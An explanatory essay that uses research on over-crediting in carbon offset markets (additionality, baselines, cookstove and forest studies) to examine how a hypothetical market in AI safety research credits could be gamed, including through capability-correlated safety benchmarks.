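# Why many carbon offsets failed, and what that means for AI safety research credits

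## How carbon credits work and what an AI safety credit would be

A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, that its seller claims to have kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. An airline, a factory or a government can buy the credit and count the tonne as its own. A credit used to cancel the buyer's emissions is called an offset. The idea took shape in the late 1980s, according to Offset Guide's *What are carbon crediting programs*. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a company that finds its own cuts expensive can get the same benefit by paying for cheaper cuts elsewhere.

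AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. An AI safety credit, modelled on the carbon credit, would let an AI company that is required to do a certain amount of this research pay an outside group to do part of it and count that part toward the requirement. Nobody runs such a market today. Carbon markets have existed for two decades, and many of the tonnes they sold would have stayed out of the atmosphere anyway, existed mainly on paper, or came back later when a forest burned.

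### From project to retired credit

A crediting programme issues credits and writes the rules for them. For each kind of project, it approves a methodology, which sets out how to measure what the project achieved. The largest programme, run by the United Nations, had approved methodologies for more than 100 project types.

Someone with a project then picks a methodology and describes the project in a document. The project owner might be a factory owner with a new boiler, a landowner with a forest, or a company that hands out efficient cookstoves. The document includes a baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. An outside auditor, accredited by the programme, checks the document, and the programme registers the project. While the project runs, its owner keeps records of fuel burned or trees standing, which an auditor later checks. The programme issues credits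 only after this second check, and enters them in a registry, an electronic ledger that tracks who holds each one.

Credits then trade more or less like a commodity. Exchanges handle large standardised volumes, brokers arrange one-off deals, and retailers bundle credits from several projects for companies and private customers. Buyers and sellers rarely publish the terms of direct deals, which can leave regulators and other traders uninformed, according to Betz, Michaelowa and colleagues (2022) in *The Carbon Market Challenge*. Trading ends when a final buyer retires the credit. The registry marks it as used so that nobody can sell it again, and the buyer makes its claim.

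Most of what matters happens at the point of issue, where the arithmetic is short:

reduction = baseline emissions − (project emissions + leakage)

Suppose a factory replaces an old coal boiler that would have emitted an estimated 1,000 tonnes this year, which is the baseline. The new boiler emits 600 tonnes. The factory sold the old one to a nearby workshop, whose emissions rose by 50 tonnes as a result, and this increase is the leakage. The reduction is 1,000 − (600 + 50) = 350 tonnes, so the programme issues 350 credits.

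A meter can confirm the 600 tonnes, and with some effort an auditor can confirm the 50. Nobody can confirm the 1,000, because the old boiler never ran that year. If the factory would have run it less and emitted only 800 tonnes, the true reduction was 150 tonnes and the programme issued 200 credits too many, which is called over-crediting. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) measures over-crediting with the offset achievement ratio, which is the reductions found by independent studies divided by the credits issued. For the boiler, the ratio would be 150/350, or about 43%.

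### What can be wrong with a tonne

A project has additionality if it would not have happened without the credit money. Additionality is the all-or-nothing version of the baseline problem. A wind farm that makes a good profit from selling electricity is not additional, because its owner would have built it anyway. Similarly, if the factory was going to replace its boiler this year anyway, it would have the new boiler and the workshop would have the old one even without credits, so the true reduction is zero.

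The baseline can also be wrong for a project that is clearly additional. Suppose a village protects its forest only because of the credit money. If the baseline assumes that the village would otherwise have lost half its trees, but similar villages nearby lost only a tenth, most of the credits stand for trees that nobody was going to cut.

Leakage is harm that a project shifts somewhere else. For example, a logging company that loses access to one valley may move its crews to the next one.

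Another issue is permanence, or whether the result lasts as long as the claim based on it. Leaving coal unburned this year avoids this year's emissions, whatever happens later. But a forest fire in year twelve can release the carbon that a buyer used in year two to offset a flight's emissions, which are still in the atmosphere. To cover such losses, some programmes keep a share of their credits unsold in a buffer pool.

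Double counting happens when two parties claim the same tonne of emission reductions. For example, a country might host a project, let the owner sell the credits to a foreign airline, and also count the lower emissions towards its own national target. Neither the airline's accounts nor the country's would show the error by themselves.

Some rules in these systems lead to too few credits. Betz and colleagues give the example of a wind plant that runs for 30 years but may earn credits for only 10. If its owner needed the credit money to build it, its emissions cuts in the later 20 years are a benefit that no buyer can claim. Whether such uncredited cuts outweigh the excess credits issued under other rules is an empirical question.

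### Caps, credits and the people who buy them

People often use "carbon market" for two different arrangements. Under cap-and-trade, a regulator caps the total emissions of a group of companies, divides the cap into allowances of one tonne each, and gives or auctions these to the companies. Each company must hand in an allowance for every tonne it emits. The European Union's system, the largest when Betz and colleagues wrote, covered more than 11,000 installations and airlines and about 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. If one company sells an allowance to another, the seller has to emit a tonne less and the buyer may emit a tonne more, so the total stays the same. The regulator only needs to know how much each company emitted.

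Crediting against a baseline has no fixed total. Projects receive units only after earning them, and almost anyone can set up a project. The regulator now needs to know a project's actual emissions and also what emissions would have been without it.

The two arrangements are linked when a regulator lets companies under a cap hand in credits instead of allowances. If the cap is 1,000 tonnes and the companies use 50 credits, they may emit 1,050 tonnes. If all 50 credits are sound, emissions outside the cap are 50 tonnes lower, so total emissions are the same as they would be without the credits. If none are sound, total emissions are 50 tonnes higher. Betz and colleagues conclude that, in general, each credit without a real reduction behind it loosens the cap by one tonne.

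Buyers have little reason to notice a bad credit. Someone who buys bad coal finds out when it won't burn, but a company that hands in a bad credit gets the same legal right as it would from a good one, and probably paid less for it. Sellers want more credits and buyers want cheaper ones, so both gain from lenient rules. Betz and colleagues name environmental campaign groups as the only players who will always object to inflated numbers.

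Compliance buyers are companies that buy credits to meet a legal requirement. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set binding targets for industrialised countries, created the same kind of demand among governments. A country could cut its own emissions, buy spare allowances from another country, or buy credits. Voluntary buyers have no such requirement. They are mostly corporations that want to make a public claim about their emissions, and the price they pay depends partly on how attractive a project looks, which the Offset Guide calls "project charisma". According to *Carbon credit markets*, from 10 New Insights in Climate Science, voluntary buyers accounted for 76% of the nearly 250 million credits retired in 2024.

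Five programmes come up again and again in the research on carbon credits:

- The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the Kyoto Protocol's main crediting scheme, credited projects in developing countries and let countries with binding targets use the credits to help meet them.
- Joint Implementation, also a Kyoto scheme, credited projects in countries that had binding targets of their own.
- California's Compliance Offset Program issues credits that companies can hand in under the state's cap-and-trade system, and its forest projects reward landowners for keeping more carbon in their trees than the baseline assumes.
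- Verra, a private non-profit organisation, runs the Verified Carbon Standard and issues credits mainly for voluntary buyers.
- The Gold Standard, another non-profit, accepts projects that follow CDM methodologies but sets further criteria on top.

The two Kyoto schemes issued most carbon credits. Probst and colleagues attribute 3.3 billion to them, or 63% of the total excluding small domestic schemes, and 1.9 billion to independent programmes such as Verra.

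### What an AI safety credit would be

An AI safety credit is a certificate for a unit of AI safety research that someone else did. The buyer would be an obligated developer, meaning an AI company with a legal or self-imposed duty to do a minimum amount of safety research, and it could count the credit towards that duty. The system would closely resemble carbon crediting, with a university group or non-profit lab in place of the forest owner. A crediting programme would decide what counts as a unit, auditors would check that the work took place, and a registry would make sure that only one company used each unit.

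A developer might want to buy safety credits because safety research uses chips that could otherwise serve customers or build stronger models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a leading lab that divides its computing power among these three uses, with 5% going to safety in the reference case. A lab in that position, if told to do much more safety research, would be glad to pay someone else who could do it for less.

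As of December 2026, no market in AI safety credits exists, and the obligation that would create demand for one is mostly missing too. So far there are pledges, calls and proposals. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024, Bengio and other senior AI researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan cites both as forerunners of the current debate. In September 2026, six US companies signed a White House accord on AI, whose commitments Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe as voluntary in *AISN #83*. The accord deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, rather than setting a quota of research.

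*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, probably comes closest to the full idea. It proposes that the government require AI companies to use a minimum share of their compute, such as 25%, for safety research and publish the code and results. A company could instead donate that compute to outside safety non-profits. Companies would thus have a duty that they could meet by donating compute for others to do the research, but they would not receive certificates for units of finished research. They would get credit only for the compute they donated, and nobody would have to work out what the non-profits would have done without it.

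Several other market schemes for AI sound like safety credits, but none of them lets one company count another organisation's safety work as its own. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for large training runs. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market to make AI more efficient. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for companies that raise their own spending on security research.

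### An invented developer that owes 100 units

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer has a duty to do 100 units of safety research in a year. A unit could be a year of one researcher's time or a fixed amount of compute. The developer does 60 units itself and buys 40 credits from an outside lab that did 40 units that year, so on paper it has met its duty.

Now let *a* be the share of those 40 credits that are additional, so that the research behind them would not have happened without the developer's money. The research that the duty actually brought about is

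60 + 40*a*

and the shortfall against the duty is

40(1 − *a*).

| Share of credits that are additional (*a*) | New research from the 40 credits | Total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.16 | 6.4 | 66.4 | 33.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The developer reports 100 units in every row. The 0.16 is based on carbon markets, where Probst and colleagues estimated that less than 16% of the credits they studied were real reductions. It is an illustration, not a forecast for AI safety research, where nobody has such a figure. It also doesn't quite match the example here, because the carbon estimate covers exaggerated quantities as well as projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

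In the third row, the outside lab might have had grants that would have paid for 33.6 of its 40 units anyway. Those units are real and possibly very good research, but they would have existed without the developer's purchase, so they cannot make up for any of the 40 units the developer left undone.

The developer's own 60 units have no *a* attached because the duty, like a cap, requires an amount. It doesn't matter whether the company did those 60 out of obligation or because it wanted to. Once the company starts buying credits, someone has to estimate what the seller would have done otherwise, so an auditor can no longer check the duty by counting alone.

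The formula also assumes that a unit is worth the same wherever it comes from, which holds for carbon but may not hold for research. Usually, only a developer can study its own unreleased models. If the duty was meant to produce that kind of work, a developer that relies on credits from outside labs could fall short even with *a* at 1.

### Replacing a duty and adding to it

The shortfall arises because the 40 credits replaced 40 units that the developer would otherwise have done. If the developer instead does all 100 units itself and buys 40 credits on top, perhaps because it wants to support outside labs, the total is 100 + 40*a*. Even if every credit turns out to be worthless, the total is 100 and the duty is still met. The only loss is the money, which might have paid for research that needed it, but there is no less safety research than there would have been without the purchase. With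 *a* at 0.16, the same credits from the same lab leave the total 33.6 units short of the duty in the first case and 6.4 units above it in the second.

A worthless carbon credit used to comply with an emissions cap allows a tonne of emissions that the cap would have prevented, but one that a company buys after making all its own cuts has little effect.

The first case assumes that the developer would have done all 100 units without credits, and defenders of credits have a serious reply: perhaps it wouldn't have. Lawmakers might never have passed a duty of 100 if companies had no cheaper way to meet part of it, and the Offset Guide says that offsets developed as a tool for controlling the cost of climate rules. Betz and colleagues judge a carbon market by whether global emissions end up higher than they would have been without it, and the same test works for research. If the duty without credits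 would have been 70 units, a scheme that yields 60 + 40*a* does better when *a* is above 0.25. If it would have been 100, the scheme can at best match it, and does worse when *a* is below 1. So the case for letting credits replace a duty needs a reasonable estimate of *a* and some evidence that the duty would have been weaker without credits. That evidence is at least as hard to get as the estimate, because it depends on a further counterfactual about politics.

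Voluntary purchases can also be harmful, because a company with no legal duty can still respond to buying credits by doing less itself. The 10 New Insights review describes the risk of a "delay effect", in which companies buy credits and put off their own cuts, and cites an analysis of oil majors that used credits to justify continued production of oil and gas. If the invented developer had promised 100 units only in a press release, then done 60 and bought 40, every line of the table above would still apply, but no regulator would ask about *a*.

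## How much of the credited carbon reduction was real

How far the hypothetical developer falls short of its duty depends on *a*, the share of its credits backed by new research. Several groups of researchers have estimated a similar share for carbon credits, and most of their estimates are low.

### Where the 16% comes from

Probst and colleagues searched academic databases, used software to rank almost 65,000 results by likely relevance, and kept 65 studies after reading the best candidates. Fourteen of these evaluated carbon-credited projects, covering 2,346 projects if each is counted once for every study that evaluated it. The other 51 evaluated similar work that earned no credits, such as handing out efficient cookstoves, and the team used them only to help interpret the results. Four of the 14 didn't fit the calculation, so the percentage is based on ten studies.

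To qualify, a study had to compare projects with a credible baseline. Some researchers used similar land or households outside the scheme, and some used a factory's records from before it could earn credits. Others replaced a project's assumptions with values from the scientific literature. AI safety credits would need similar comparisons, which may be harder to find. Researchers can use satellite images to compare a protected forest with thousands of unprotected plots, but a lab that sells safety research may have only a few peers, all with different staff and funders.

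For each project, Probst and colleagues calculate the offset achievement ratio:

OAR = *A* × *I* / *C*

Here *C* is the number of credits the project received, *I* is the reduction it achieved, and *A* is the additionality factor, which runs from 0 (not additional) to 1 (fully additional). In the boiler example, we assumed that the factory needed the credit money, so *A* was 1 and the ratio was 43%. If half of a group of such factories needed the money, *A* would be 0.5 and the ratio would be 0.5 × 150/350, or about 21%.

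The figure for each project type is the average of its projects' ratios, weighted by the credits each project received. Suppose one project has 900 credits and a ratio of 10%, and another has 100 credits and a ratio of 80%. The plain average is 45%, but only 170 of the 1,000 credits are sound, so the weighted average is 17%.

The paper's estimate covers 972 million credits, or 19% of those issued by the main programmes. It estimates that 812 million of these had no real reduction behind them, a shortfall larger than Germany's annual emissions. The remaining 160 million are about 16.5% of the total, slightly more than the "less than 16%" in the paper's abstract. Some of the 972 million credits came from projects that nobody had studied. For cookstoves and avoided deforestation, the authors applied the average ratio of real reductions to credits to every credit issued under the same methodologies,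 because they considered the studied projects a representative sample.

### Results by project type

| Project type | Evidence behind the ratio | Offset achievement ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China (CDM) | 1 study, 1,494 credited projects | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the US (California's programme) | 2 studies, 106 projects | 0% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 2 studies, 52 projects | 11% |
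| Destroying SF6, an industrial greenhouse gas | 2 studies, 5 projects (together with HFC-23) | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | 3 studies, 48 projects | 25% |
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | the same 2 studies as for SF6 | 68% |

Projects fell short for different reasons. Wind farms earned most of their money from electricity, American landowners enrolled forests they were already logging lightly, and cookstove and avoided-deforestation projects started from inflated estimates. Some chemical plants produced extra HFC-23, a waste gas, to be paid for destroying it. Even so, HFC-23 projects did best, probably because a plant has no reason to destroy the gas unless it is paid to or a law requires it.

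The hypothetical developer would reach 87 units out of 100 if its 40 credits were as good as the HFC-23 credits, but would stay at 60 if they were like the Chinese wind credits. It could learn little about the credits it had bought from an average across all types.

Probst and colleagues entered the two zeros because researchers had found no statistically significant effect, which doesn't prove there was none. A real effect can be too small to stand out from ordinary variation between forests or wind farms. An average of zero can also hide differences between projects. Stapp and colleagues studied 90 of the American forest projects and found that investment firms cut fewer trees after joining while other owners cut more, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

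### How far to trust the figure

Entering small effects as zero makes the total too low, but most of the other known gaps make it too high. The cookstove studies didn't test whether the projects would have happened anyway or whether they caused leakage. The avoided-deforestation studies used the projects' own figures for carbon per hectare, which Bomfim and colleagues found to be 23–30% above the scientific literature in a sample of 12 projects. The calculation also leaves out double counting and permanence, so a forest that later burned down still counts as a success.

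The ten studies also cover only part of the market. Probst and colleagues found no qualifying studies of industrial manufacturing projects (24% of all credits) or waste management projects (5%). They call the 812 million a lower bound, because some of the credits they didn't examine must be bad too. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that 84% of the other 4 billion or so credits are bad. Projects that cut nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants, which the calculation left out, probably receive too few credits under their newest rules. The evidence is also mostly about projects that avoid emissions, as 10 New Insights in Climate Science points out, so we can learn little from it about projects that take carbon out of the air.

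Only 9 of the 65 studies used a randomised trial, and most of these were about cookstoves. In one, Aung and colleagues gave new stoves to 96 of 187 Indian households and found no significant drop in firewood use. A trial of that size could easily miss a moderate drop.

Researchers can also disagree about the same project. West and colleagues and Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues independently evaluated 26 of the same avoided-deforestation projects. On average, West's group found that 10.5% of the credits were real and Guizar-Coutiño's found 18.5%. Their estimates for individual projects had a correlation of only 0.4. Both groups found large over-crediting, so the disagreement matters less for judging the market as a whole than for judging whether a particular project's credits were real.

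### The two Kyoto schemes as a whole

Two earlier reviews covered a wider range of projects, but their authors judged how believable credits were instead of measuring reductions.

In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a study for the European Commission, Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) examined the CDM's rules and how real projects had applied them. They rated each project type by how likely its credits were to be additional and not overstated. Project types with a low rating accounted for 73% of the 4.8 billion credits that the projects could have earned between 2013 and 2020, and those with a high rating accounted for 7%.

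The result depends heavily on wind and hydropower, which both got a low rating and make up about 3.1 billion of the 4.8 billion credits. Without them, the low-rated share falls to about 26%. Cames and colleagues also found that the CDM as a whole had not improved, even though many of its rules had. In 2007, about two thirds of the credits came from projects with no income besides credits, such as those that destroy waste gases. For 2013–2020, such projects made up less than a quarter of the potential supply.

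IETA (2017), the trade association for emissions trading, objected in a rebuttal that the reviewers had relied on paperwork and hardly spoken to developers, who know that clean-energy projects in poor countries often stall even when they look profitable. It added that many projects had stalled when the CDM market shrank, which suggests that they had needed the money. These are fair points against a review that rated likelihoods from documents. But the stalled projects show only that some would-be sellers depended on credits, and the dispute is mostly about projects that went ahead. Chan and Huenteler, whose study supplied the 0% in the table, tested this more directly for Chinese wind power. They found no significant evidence that credited wind farms were less financially viable than those built without credits.

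IETA also said that Cames and colleagues had no evidence for extending their concerns to California or the voluntary market. Probst and colleagues have since provided some, estimating that 0% of the credited reductions were real for California's forest credits and 25% for Verra's avoided-deforestation credits. According to Carbon Mechanisms' *CDM critique*, Germany's environment ministry had a separate group of experts review the CDM study. *CDM critique* describes the criticism of the CDM as refuted but offers no alternative estimate.

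*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reviewed the other Kyoto scheme by checking whether the additionality claims of 60 randomly sampled projects were plausible. The claims were implausible for 43% of the projects, which held 73% of the credits, so projects with more credits tended to be worse. The paper describes these ratings as subjective judgements based on limited public documents.

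Joint Implementation should have made bad credits harmless to the climate by requiring host countries to cancel one of their own emission allowances for each credit they issued. If a credit was worthless, the country would have to cut a tonne somewhere else. But about 95% of the credits came from countries that had far more allowances than they needed, mainly Russia and Ukraine, which could cancel spare allowances without cutting emissions. The scheme had issued 872 million credits by March 2015. Multiplying that by 0.73 and 0.95 gives about 605 million tonnes, in line with the study's estimate that the scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. BusinessGreen's *Kyoto protocol's carbon credit scheme 'increased emissions by 600m tonnes'* reports that UN officials confirmed that figure.

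Much of this ended up in the EU's cap-and-trade system, which had accepted more than 560 million of the credits by April 2015. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the credits weakened the EU's emissions target by about 400 million tonnes.

The three reviews broadly agree, but they aren't fully independent. Lambert Schneider of the Oeko-Institut, a German research institute, co-wrote the Joint Implementation review and the Probst synthesis, and commented on the draft of the CDM study. Several of his co-authors on the synthesis, including West, wrote studies that it draws on. This overlap is common in a small field and doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it makes checks by other people more valuable.

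### New estimates in 2025 and 2026

Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) reviewed the literature on offsets in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* and concluded that the most widely used programmes often overestimate their impact by a factor of five to ten or more. That would mean 20% or less of the credited reduction was real, though this estimate comes from existing studies, not a new measurement.

In 2025, researchers examined 48 avoided-deforestation projects that had issued up to 228 million credits by the end of 2022. They estimated that only about 35 million of these credits, or 15%, were likely to be real, according to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre. In 2026, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. They found that 36 of the projects had reduced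 forest loss, although the effect was statistically significant for only 12. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided forest loss as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). The evaluations therefore supported about 9% of the claimed avoided loss, well below the 25% that Probst and colleagues found.

The typical project in this group claimed about 4 times too much. The overall figure is worse because a few of the largest issuers exaggerated the most. Without the nine largest, the factor falls to about 4.0. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, achieved more than they claimed. *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment, 2025) quotes Lezak, who co-wrote the Romm review, as saying that the failures were "not due to a few bad apples". The forest results partly support that, since the worst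 projects accounted for much of the excess but the others still claimed about four times too much.

### What the crediting programmes reply

Verra disputes the forest studies, arguing that developers choose places where the forest is in acute danger for local reasons and that the studies' comparison areas don't reflect this danger. If so, the studies would underestimate what the projects saved. No study can rule this out completely, but Swinfield and colleagues found that projects tended to be more remote and more densely forested than the reference areas that developers themselves had picked, which suggests the projects' forests were in less danger. They also cite a calculation by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues that a hidden risk factor would need several times the effect of the strongest known one to undermine the evidence of over-crediting.

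Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* calls the West result "discredited". Some critics of such studies argue that global satellite maps miss forest loss that the projects' custom maps pick up. Swinfield and colleagues found the opposite inside 36 projects, where the EU's tropical forest map showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, against 0.17% in the projects' own reports. When they counted degraded forest as forest and included only long-term losses, the two sources gave similar rates. They couldn't repeat the check in the reference areas, because project documents don't report loss rates there.

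The dispute over cookstoves is harder to settle. Gold Standard says its projects save 2.4 to 3.2 tonnes per stove per year, and lists studies with similar numbers. If only 11% of that were real, the true saving would be about 0.3 tonnes, far below any figure on the list. However, one listed study estimates 7.5 tonnes over five years, or 1.5 a year, which would make Gold Standard's figure up to about twice the true saving. Several others describe what a stove could save if people used it well, rather than what credited projects achieved. Most of the evidence behind the 11% comes from Gill-Wiehl and colleagues, who, as Gold Standard points out, recalculated the credits of 51 projects from published values instead of measuring fuel use in those projects' kitchens. There is good evidence of over-crediting, but weaker evidence that it is as much as tenfold.

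Programmes also argue that their critics are judging old rules. In Mongabay India's *Nine projects in India produced problematic carbon credits in 2024 says report* (2025), Verra's chief executive, Mandy Rambharos, noted that many of the criticised projects used methodologies that Verra had since updated. The figures above do mostly concern older methodologies. But Rambharos also said that Verra had yet to register any projects under some of the updated ones, so those had no results to compare with the old record.

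## Choosing what one credit measures

Carbon markets have an advantage that AI safety credits would lack. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same physical quantity in Kenya as in Canada. Independent researchers could work out how many credits were real because buyers, sellers and critics already agreed on what counted as real.

Few projects directly measure the gas they keep out of the air. Most estimate it from things easier to observe, such as satellite images of trees or survey answers. Cookstove projects rely on a particularly long series of such estimates, and researchers have checked most of them.

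### From a stove to a tonne

A cookstove project hands out stoves that burn less fuel, or a cleaner one, and earns credits for the emissions this avoids. For a wood stove, the calculation looks roughly like this:

credits = stoves × share in use × share of meals × wood saved per stove × share not regrown × emission factor

- The share in use is the percentage of stoves that families actually light, and the share of meals is how much of their cooking they do on them. Many families keep the old stove going next to the new one, which researchers call stacking.
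- The wood saved is the difference between what a family burned before and what it burns now. Projects rarely weigh the "before" and mostly take it from default values, published figures or surveys.
- The share not regrown matters because a tree that grows back takes up the carbon again. Only wood that the landscape doesn't replace should earn credits.
- The emission factor converts a tonne of fuel into tonnes of greenhouse gas.

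The 11% for cookstoves is based mostly on *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024), which covers 51 projects in 25 countries. The team ran the calculation many times with inputs drawn from published ranges and compared the results with the credits issued. The projects' own surveys found that families used 86% of the stoves and cooked 98% of their meals on them. Independent field studies found 58% and 52%. The projects' figures for how much of the wood would not grow back were on average three times the published estimates.

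These errors multiply. An invented project with 1,000 stoves would avoid 3,000 tonnes a year if families cooked every meal on them and none of the wood regrew. If its owner enters 86%, 98% and an unregrown share of 90%, it earns 3,000 × 0.86 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 2,280 credits. With 58%, 52% and 30%, it earns about 270. The project gets more than eight times as many credits as it should, although none of its inputs is more than three times too high.

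The real projects had received 26.7 million credits for reductions of about 2.9 million tonnes, 9.2 times as many as they should have (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5). One input would, on its own, have produced too few credits. An early agreement had prohibited the CDM from crediting reduced deforestation, so its cookstove rules calculate emissions as if families would otherwise have burned a fossil fuel, which has a lower emission factor.

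The methodologies let project owners choose the sources for most inputs, and the owners chose sources that gave them more credits. Better estimates of how much wood does not grow back had been public for eight years, but every project in the sample used higher ones. Some projects kept records of fuel purchases but left them out of the calculation.

### Why meters did better than surveys

The amount of over-crediting depended heavily on how a methodology tracked stove use:

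| Methodology and stove | How it tracks stove use | Times too many credits (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Standard metered, pellet stoves | Meters or fuel sales for every household | 1.5 (0.6–2.4) |
| Gold Standard main method, firewood stoves | Weighing fuel for several days in a sample of homes, plus surveys | 8.9 (0–26.9) |
| Gold Standard simplified, firewood stoves | Short surveys | 19.8 (2.5–37.2) |
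| CDM method for efficient stoves, firewood | Short surveys | 23.5 (0–49.3) |

The default survey in the last row asks families whether they used the new stove in the past week or month. A "yes" counts as full-time use for the whole crediting period of one or two years, with a discount if the family says it also used the old stove. The person asking works for the project, and people tend to give the answer they think their visitor wants. Weighing the fuel is better, but families may use the new stove more while project staff are in the kitchen. A meter records use in every household all year without relying on families' answers.

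The contrast is probably a bit smaller than it looks in the table. Only three projects used meters, and Gill-Wiehl and colleagues accepted the meter readings as reported but corrected the survey answers. Part of the 23.5 comes from high figures for fuel consumption and for wood that doesn't grow back, which have little to do with how the method tracks stove use.

Meters also leave some steps in the calculation unmeasured. They record the pellets a family burned this year, and the methodology then assumes that the family would have cooked just as much on the old stove. But people often cook more when cooking gets cheaper, by about 22% in the studies that Gill-Wiehl and colleagues used. Meters can't measure this rebound effect or how much of the wood would have regrown, which is why even metered projects got about 1.5 times as many credits as they should have.

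A randomised trial avoids most of the chain by comparing the wood that families burn with and without the new stove. An Indian trial by Aung and colleagues found no significant saving. Probst and colleagues report that 40% of the families given a new stove in that trial kept using the old one. The trial's researchers suspected that some families were also cooking larger meals. Counting the stoves delivered would not have revealed the lack of savings.

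### What a unit of safety research could be

A buyer of AI safety research wants less risk from AI, just as a buyer of carbon credits wants less carbon dioxide in the air. Nobody can directly measure a reduction in AI risk, so a crediting programme would have to count a proxy.

| Unit | What an auditor can count | How a seller can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Invoices and payroll | Pay more for the same work, or rename existing spending |
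| Researcher hours | Contracts and timesheets | Use inexperienced staff, or log other work as safety research |
| Compute | Chip-hours recorded by a data centre | Run wasteful or repeated experiments |
| Papers | Publications and acceptances | Split up results, or submit many AI-written papers |
| Benchmark gains | Test scores before and after | Switch to a bigger model, or pick a flattering metric |
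| Reduced risk | Nothing directly | Pick favourable assumptions about harm |

Research spending is the easiest measure to audit, but using it removes much of the reason to trade. Companies buy carbon credits because somebody else can cut a tonne of emissions more cheaply. If one credit stands for $1 million of research spending, the hypothetical developer's 40 credits represent $40 million of spending, no matter who does the work. A lab that found a way to do the same research for half the money would earn half as many credits. The developer could expect a discount mainly from labs that already had other funding, whose research is the most likely to have happened anyway. Sellers can also relabel work they were already doing, a familiar problem with tax credits for research.

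If one credit measures an hour of research, there is again a reason to trade, because a university group may pay its researchers less than a leading AI company does. But an hour from a new student would count as much as an hour from someone who has spent ten years on the problem, and the seller decides who does the work. A programme could give more weight to experienced researchers' hours, but it would then need a rule for who counts as experienced, and sellers would collect whatever the rule rewards.

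The duty is meant to reduce risk, so reduced risk would be the best unit if anyone could measure it. The closest available measure is a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of these and found that 81% test only for risks that the designers had already defined, and 79% mainly report pass or fail rates, which ignore how bad a failure would be. They point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm it does.

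In one example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. The scores look similar, but hateful requests are almost three times as common in real conversations, so about six times as many of them would get through. To turn a score into a quantity of risk, a programme would need to know how often each kind of request occurs and how much damage each answer does. A seller would have the same reasons to choose these inputs generously as with the share of unregrown wood in carbon offsets.

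### Telling safety research from capabilities research

Whatever unit it uses, a programme also has to decide which work counts as safety research. Counting hours, chips or papers doesn't show whether the research makes a model safer or just more capable. Companies already do capabilities research to make better products, so a credit scheme doesn't need to support it.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how well safety benchmarks separate safety from capability in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used a standard statistical method to find the weighted combination that best told the models apart. This combination, which accounted for about 71% of the differences between the models' results, gave each model a capabilities score. They then ranked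 the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
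| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people equally regardless of age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to trick a model into harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

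For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability, and the team found it hard to predict which ones from a description of the topic.

A property can be important despite a high correlation, and people do want models that avoid misconceptions. But if the scores rise whenever companies train bigger models, they will rise without a safety programme, much as the Chinese wind farms would have been built without carbon money. An outside lab that ran TruthfulQA on last year's model and this year's could report a large gain that it did nothing to produce.

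A programme could prevent this by requiring sellers to test the same model before and after applying their method. Researchers have tried similar norms voluntarily. Ren and colleagues describe how early work on robustness used metrics that controlled for capability, but later papers moved away from them. The norm might hold up better if payment depended on following it.

The choice of metric would still matter. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers measure it in at least two common ways. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. A seller who could choose between them could pick the more favorable one, as cookstove project owners could with their list of permitted inputs.

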